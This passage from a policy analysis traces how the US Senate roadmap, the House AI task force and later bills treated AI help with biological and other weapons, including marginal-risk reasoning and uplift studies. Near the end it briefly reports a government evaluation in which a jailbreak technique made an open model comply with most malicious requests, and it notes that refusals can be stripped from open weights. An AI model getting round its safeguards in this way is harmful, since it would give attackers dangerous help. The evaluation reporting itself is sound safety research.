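In the roadmap's appendix, the AI Working Group repeated the eighth forum's call for better measurement, writing that participants had agreed on the need for more research, including "standard baselines for risk assessment". Alexander Titus had asked for baselines, and Rocco Casagrande had admitted that his own work lacked them. However, the senators did not include a baseline in their proposed regime, though Romney's group included one in its bill that December.

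The roadmap's preference for capabilities matches the approach Anthropic and OpenAI had described to the forum, in which both companies tied their precautions to test results. Andrew Ng's alternative, to regulate applications of AI, is the basis of the chapter on high-impact uses such as housing and health care. The roadmap mentions computing power, which Bengio had used as an early warning, only as a possible proxy.

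The senators dropped the stricter proposals, including Bengio and Stuart Russell's demand that developers prove a model is safe, Russell's red lines, and the licences Malo Bourgon had asked for. Schumer's own position also weakened. In his closing text for the forum, he had wanted the government to enforce guardrails, but five months later he and his colleagues were encouraging companies to meet industry standards.

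Casagrande's evidence left no visible trace. The summary of the eighth forum doesn't mention biology or any weapon, let alone Gryphon's tests of chatbots.

### Reactions to the roadmap

The warmest response came from the NSCEB, the commission that the senators had recommended, so it was hardly independent. In the commission's press release of 20 May 2024, Jason Kelly, then its chair, thanked the senators for their partnership and credited Young's leadership. The commission promised legislative recommendations later that year, including ongoing risk assessments.

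The Future of Life Institute praised the senators' understanding of the questions but feared that leaving the answers to committees would take too long, especially with an election in November. Besides licences and independent audits, it wanted Congress to ban developers from training general-purpose models on the most dangerous biological research. It admitted that existing models had not yet significantly increased anyone's ability to carry out a biological attack. Its evidence of danger was mostly about where the technology was heading. This evidence included the drug-discovery system Russell had mentioned, which generated designs for 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours.

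Civil society groups were harsher. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, complained that the roadmap read as if OpenAI's chief executive and technology lobbyists had written it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, objected that a long list of proposals could not replace enforceable law. These critics were mainly concerned with discrimination, jobs and surveillance, but the complaint about vagueness applies at least as well to the roadmap's weapons proposals. The charge of industry influence is harder to judge for those proposals, because companies would certainly prefer voluntary standards to a licence, but few would have asked Congress to consider classifying their products.

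Some opponents of regulation were pleased with the roadmap. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was glad that it proposed no new agency and did not attack open source. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had spoken at the second forum, cited it as a sign that the AI safety movement was fading. Mowshowitz thought both had missed what was in it. He argued that if the government ever classified a model or controlled its export, nobody could legally publish its weights, so two of the mildest-sounding items could lead to the strictest limits on open source. He considered the roadmap a modest win because it included almost every serious safety proposal in some form that a committee could take up.

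*US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that Schumer defended this piecemeal approach at a conference before the roadmap came out. He said the Senate wouldn't wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" and that committees would turn the pieces into bills as they became ready. His example was Amy Klobuchar's work on AI in elections, which was nearly finished.

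That is a reasonable way to legislate on elections, where one committee clearly has jurisdiction. But a law on AI and weapons could involve the committees on commerce, armed services, energy, homeland security and intelligence, and each could wait for another to begin. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that this kind of problem was a major reason the four senators formed their group.

### The bills of late 2026

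The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a law to regulate frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate the largest AI developers. California's law requires them to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. At the federal level, the Belfer Center at Harvard still describes the safeguards on frontier models as mostly voluntary.

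*The strongest AI bills yet*, by Hashim and colleagues, compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would regulate frontier AI as a whole, set up evaluations, let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. A model that gave real help with a biological weapon would be an obvious candidate for blocking.

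The MONITOR Act, from California Democrat Adam Schiff, most resembles the licence that Romney's group suggested in April 2024, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sets no binding federal safety standards, so it wouldn't itself set a limit on uplift.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which could help with models that are dangerous before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. This liability rule suits an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers better than a chatbot that answers a terrorist's questions, because in the chatbot case a person deliberately causes the harm. Most of the Act's measures would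 not start for 18 months.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, which leaves almost no time to pass any of them.

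## The House Task Force Report on AI-Enabled Weapons

The House task force published its report on 17 December 2024. It saw little reason yet to restrict even the AI models that anyone can download. Two days later, Mitt Romney introduced the Senate bill on extreme risks. His group wanted a federal office that could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, had set up the task force that February. It had 24 members, half from each party, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). The chair was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, and the co-chair was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had studied computer science. The members worked with the House committees that would have to write any bills, according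 to the announcement from Jeffries's office, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). The four senators, by contrast, had worked outside their committees.

Iyer and Hendrix (2024) write in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* that the House report has 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The findings are what the members believed about AI, and the recommendations are what they thought Congress should do. The findings make the House report easier to check than the Senate roadmap, where the four senators mostly skipped them.

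### Where weapons appear

CBRN weapons have no chapter of their own. The four chapters where a reader would expect to find them differ a good deal:

| Chapter | Relevant findings | Relevant recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Adversaries are adopting AI for military use | Oversee the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons; support international cooperation on military AI |
| Open and closed systems | There is limited evidence for restricting open models | Keep monitoring the risks of open models; concentrate on demonstrable harms and physical threats |
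| Research, development and standards | General findings on research and technical standards | None specific to CBRN weapons |
| Health care | AI could speed up drug development | None on weapons |

The national security chapter is mainly about the armed forces' use of AI. The Washington Times (2024) summarized the weapons content as a call for "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, with hearings led by the House Armed Services Committee. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets by itself, might be a drone with an ordinary explosive, and Congress can oversee it because the Pentagon buys it. That oversight would not cover a person using a chatbot at home to learn how to grow a virus.

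The health care chapter covers drug discovery but not the possibility that the same methods could produce toxic compounds, which Stuart Russell had warned senators about. Its recommendations concern matters such as safety, liability and payment.

The task force dealt with AI helping someone make a weapon mainly in its chapter on open and closed systems. According to the Reason Foundation's *House task force seeks regulations that protect AI innovation*, the members rejected broad licensing or certification of open models. They preferred federal funding, legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems, and risk management for particular kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Weapons are therefore an exception to the task force's generally favourable view of open models, but it didn't specify how much help with a weapon would be too much.

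### What marginal risk means

The case against restricting open models depends on marginal risk, the extra risk from releasing a model compared with what would exist anyway. The related term "uplift" refers to a change in one person's ability rather than the effect of a decision to release a model.

Suppose the chance of a successful biological attack in a given year is 1.0% in a world with no chatbots. It rises to 1.1% when companies offer closed chatbots, and to 1.3% when one of them publishes the weights of a similar model. Chatbots as a whole have then added 0.3 percentage points, but publishing the weights has added only 0.2. If a nearly identical open model is already on the internet, publishing another one adds almost nothing. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

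The answer depends on what an open model is compared with. In his reply to Tristan Harris about Llama 2, Mark Zuckerberg made an informal argument about marginal risk, comparing the model with the internet. Someone who compared an open model with a closed one would instead ask how much attackers gain when they can remove the safeguards and no company is monitoring their use.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a method for answering such questions. For each threat, researchers describe the attack, estimate the risk without open models, and list the existing defences. They then assess how much risk open models add and how easily society could defend against it, stating their assumptions throughout. For an attack with a known virus, for example, the existing defences include DNA synthesis screening,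 so a chatbot that explains how to order DNA adds less risk if the supplier will refuse the order.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most of those studies couldn't establish the marginal risk. That is a fair criticism of those who raised alarms, and it applies equally to anyone who claimed the risk was low.

The biology evidence available in 2024 had the same limits. Besides RAND's study of planning teams, the main public comparison came from OpenAI, which in January 2024 reported a test with 50 biology experts and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, and neither difference was statistically significant. The experts used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, which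 avoided one problem with RAND's study. But GPT-4 was a closed model, so the test didn't directly measure the effect of publishing weights.

The task force found "limited evidence that open models should be restricted". That was true in December 2024, but in biology the evidence was limited mostly because researchers had barely looked for it. The finding supports a decision not to ban open models yet, but it is much weaker support for the view that they are safe.

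### The Commerce Department's study

The task force's position closely follows a study that the Commerce Department published on 30 July 2024. President Biden's executive order had requested the study, which was written by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises the president on communications policy. NTIA considered three options: restrict the release of model weights, promote openness, or monitor the risks and prepare to act. It chose the third because it judged the evidence too thin to show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be.

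NTIA also used marginal risk as its standard and weighed it against marginal benefits, including the wider access and less concentrated control that Martin Casado had stressed at the doomsday forum. The public safety risks it considered included CBRN weapons.

Under its monitoring plan, officials would collect evidence, including through research and through audits of closed models, and compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk. If a model crossed a threshold, the government could respond, for example by restricting access to the model's weights.

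The audits of closed models are probably the best idea in the plan, even though the study is about open ones. The most capable models have usually been closed, with open models catching up later. If a closed model gives real help with a pathogen, the government knows roughly what open models will be able to do next, and it has until they catch up to prepare. Eric Schmidt had told senators in December 2023 that the gap was eighteen months to two years. That would be enough time to write a rule, though perhaps not to pass a law, while a few months would be too short for either.

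NTIA's study covered "dual-use foundation models", which Biden's order defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters and being useful for many purposes. That definition leaves out most biological design tools, so conclusions based on the study apply mainly to chatbots. Academics usually publish their design tools, so many of those most relevant to new pathogens were already open.

The NTIA report came out only a week after Meta released its largest Llama 3 model, the first open-weight model to come close to the best closed ones. NTIA must have done most of its analysis before outsiders could examine the model.

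Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) notes that Republicans had promised to repeal that order. When the task force recommended monitoring, its members could already expect the main legal basis for collecting the necessary information to disappear, as it did the following month.

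### How the principles handle rare disasters

Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024) reports that the task force listed seven principles, and describes the result as broad principles rather than detailed policy. The three that most shape the treatment of weapons are that Congress should ask whether an AI problem is really new, leave regulation to the agencies that already oversee each sector, and proceed in small steps.

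Making a biological weapon has been a federal crime since 1990, whether or not the maker uses a chatbot, so weapons look like an old problem under the novelty test. But AI may increase the number of people who could make such a weapon. A law that deters a few hundred trained specialists, most of whom have careers to lose, might be inadequate if many more people had the ability. The novelty test accounts for this only if lawmakers ask how AI changes the scale of a crime as well as whether the crime is already illegal.

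Regulation by sector works fairly well for weapons, at least for controlling materials. Federal agencies already control who may hold certain pathogens and toxins, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the use of most radioactive material. These rules can stop an attacker whether the advice came from AI or another source. Regulators who know laboratories are also more likely than a new AI agency to write sensible laboratory rules.

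But the approach depends on the sector having a working regulator. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, the main federal programme to keep terrorists from getting dangerous chemicals from industrial sites, lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it, and it was still lapsed when the task force published its report. A general-purpose chatbot also belongs to no sector. The Food and Drug Administration can review it if a company sells it as a medical device, but no agency has an obvious duty to check what information the same model can provide about nerve gas.

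Incremental action is the hardest of the three to apply to a rare disaster. The argument for it is that AI changes too quickly for one big law. Romney's fixed computing threshold, for example, would have become outdated. Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* quotes the task force as writing that it would be "unreasonable to expect Congress to enact legislation this year" that settled AI policy for good. According to the Reason Foundation, the task force wanted Congress to watch AI's real-world outcomes and adjust existing laws as needed.

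This works for a biased lending algorithm. A bank makes thousands of decisions a month, so a regulator can soon find a pattern, correct it and compensate people. But if AI doubled the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it would add an average of 1,000 deaths a year, and those deaths would almost certainly come all at once or not at all. The chance of ten years without an attack would only fall from about 99% to 98%, so Congress would learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether AI had doubled the risk.

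For weapons, monitoring has to mean testing models and people in advance, because waiting for real-world outcomes won't work. NTIA's plan allows for this. The House report's emphasis on "demonstrable harms" is more ambiguous. It allows early action if a controlled trial counts as a demonstration, but lawmakers will act too late if they require an actual victim.

An incremental approach could also have started with a small step on weapons, such as requiring developers to report the results of biology tests. Congress could then have left larger questions about licences until it had those results. The task force did not rank its 89 recommendations by urgency, which would have put such a step first.

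### Praise for restraint and complaints about speed

Business groups welcomed the report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) said the recommendations closely matched its call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". The Reason Foundation, which favours free markets, contrasted the House's caution about new rules with Europe's more prescriptive approach.

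Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had welcomed the Senate roadmap for similar reasons, explained this philosophy on a Lawfare podcast. He contrasted preventive rules, which try to anticipate everything that could happen inside the "black box", with waiting to see what happens and then responding with whatever legal tools fit. He thought the second approach had strongly influenced the House report, and he was glad the report allowed for open source.

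Thierer's policy is sensible where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, which probably covers most uses of AI. It fails for an engineered pandemic, because there may be no good tool to use afterward, and it suits open weights poorly, because no one can recall them. A supporter could reply that the same reasoning would justify banning almost any technology that someone can imagine misusing. The size of the marginal risk therefore matters a great deal, and it is a problem that so few people had measured it.

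Critics focused more on speed and corporate influence than on weapons. One expert told Fox News that the country needed "faster" and "stronger" protections than the task force had proposed, and that the report seemed, on balance, friendly to business. This general objection applies especially to a danger that Congress can't fix afterwards. Paul Scharre had made much the same point in the debate over Romney's plan.

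The co-chairs defended the modest result as necessary to reach agreement. Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) reports that the task force named no particular bills because members disagreed over wording and the attempt became counterproductive. Obernolte said it wasn't important for everyone to agree on every aspect of AI immediately, since Congress had "some runway". Campus Technology's *Congressional Task Force Releases Recommendations for AI Governance* (2025) describes Lieu presenting the report as a first step.

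The report's omission of bills was a missed opportunity on weapons, where members already had some to choose from. In July 2023, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat on the task force, had introduced H.R. 4704, which would have required the Department of Health and Human Services to assess whether AI could help people develop dangerous pathogens. The bill would not have required licences or restricted any models. It was well suited to the task force's preference for small steps and better evidence, but it lapsed when the Congress ended a few weeks after the report came out.

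Obernolte's runway also turned out to be short, at least for biology. Anthropic adopted its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 only five months later. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked Biden's order. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models of the time. Its release strengthened one argument for regulatory restraint, because a limit on American companies would not have stopped DeepSeek. It also shortened the time the government could expect between finding a dangerous capability in a closed model and seeing it in an open one.

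### What came of it in 2025 and 2026

The House does not seem to have renewed the task force in the next Congress, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the task force's general approach to open models. The plan encourages American companies to publish open-weight models. It also tells CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks with help from agencies that have expertise in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. This is close to what NTIA had proposed a year earlier, though the plan gives CAISI no power to make developers take part.

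CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. These figures measure how often the models complied, not how useful their answers were. The gap also matters less than it appears to for open-weight models, since users can remove the refusals. To estimate marginal risk, CAISI would have to compare what people can do with DeepSeek's model and without it.

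The co-chairs returned to the subject indirectly in May 2025, when they backed the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had introduced in the Senate. The bill would protect employees of AI companies who report that their employer has failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. If a tester found that a new model gives sound advice on spreading a pathogen, and managers released it anyway, the tester could go to the government without losing their job. The bill fits the task force's approach well because it produces information without regulating what companies build, but it depends on someone inside the company having run the test. It does not seem to have become law.

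Obernolte's 2026 bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis is probably the most important follow-up, since the centre does much of the monitoring the task force wanted. But Obernolte also defended a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI, which the House passed as part of a budget bill in May 2025. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. If it had survived, California probably could not have enforced the law on catastrophic risks it passed that September.

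The ban also went further than the task force, which had treated the question of when federal law should override state law as needing careful study. Congress had no national rule to replace the state laws, though there is a reasonable case for a single rule on weapons, because an attack would not be confined to one state and a different biology test in each state would be wasteful.

Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act in February 2025. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to report every year on how terrorist groups use generative AI, including to develop or deploy CBRN weapons. Such reports could track whether attackers are trying to use AI this way, which laboratory trials can't show. They would be less useful against a lone attacker unknown to the authorities.

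Congress acted first on autonomous weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2025, which President Biden signed six days after the House report came out, requires the Pentagon to report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Lawmakers had written that requirement before they saw the task force's advice. Autonomous weapons were also an easier subject for them, because the armed services committees already oversaw the Pentagon and had a bill that Congress passes every year.
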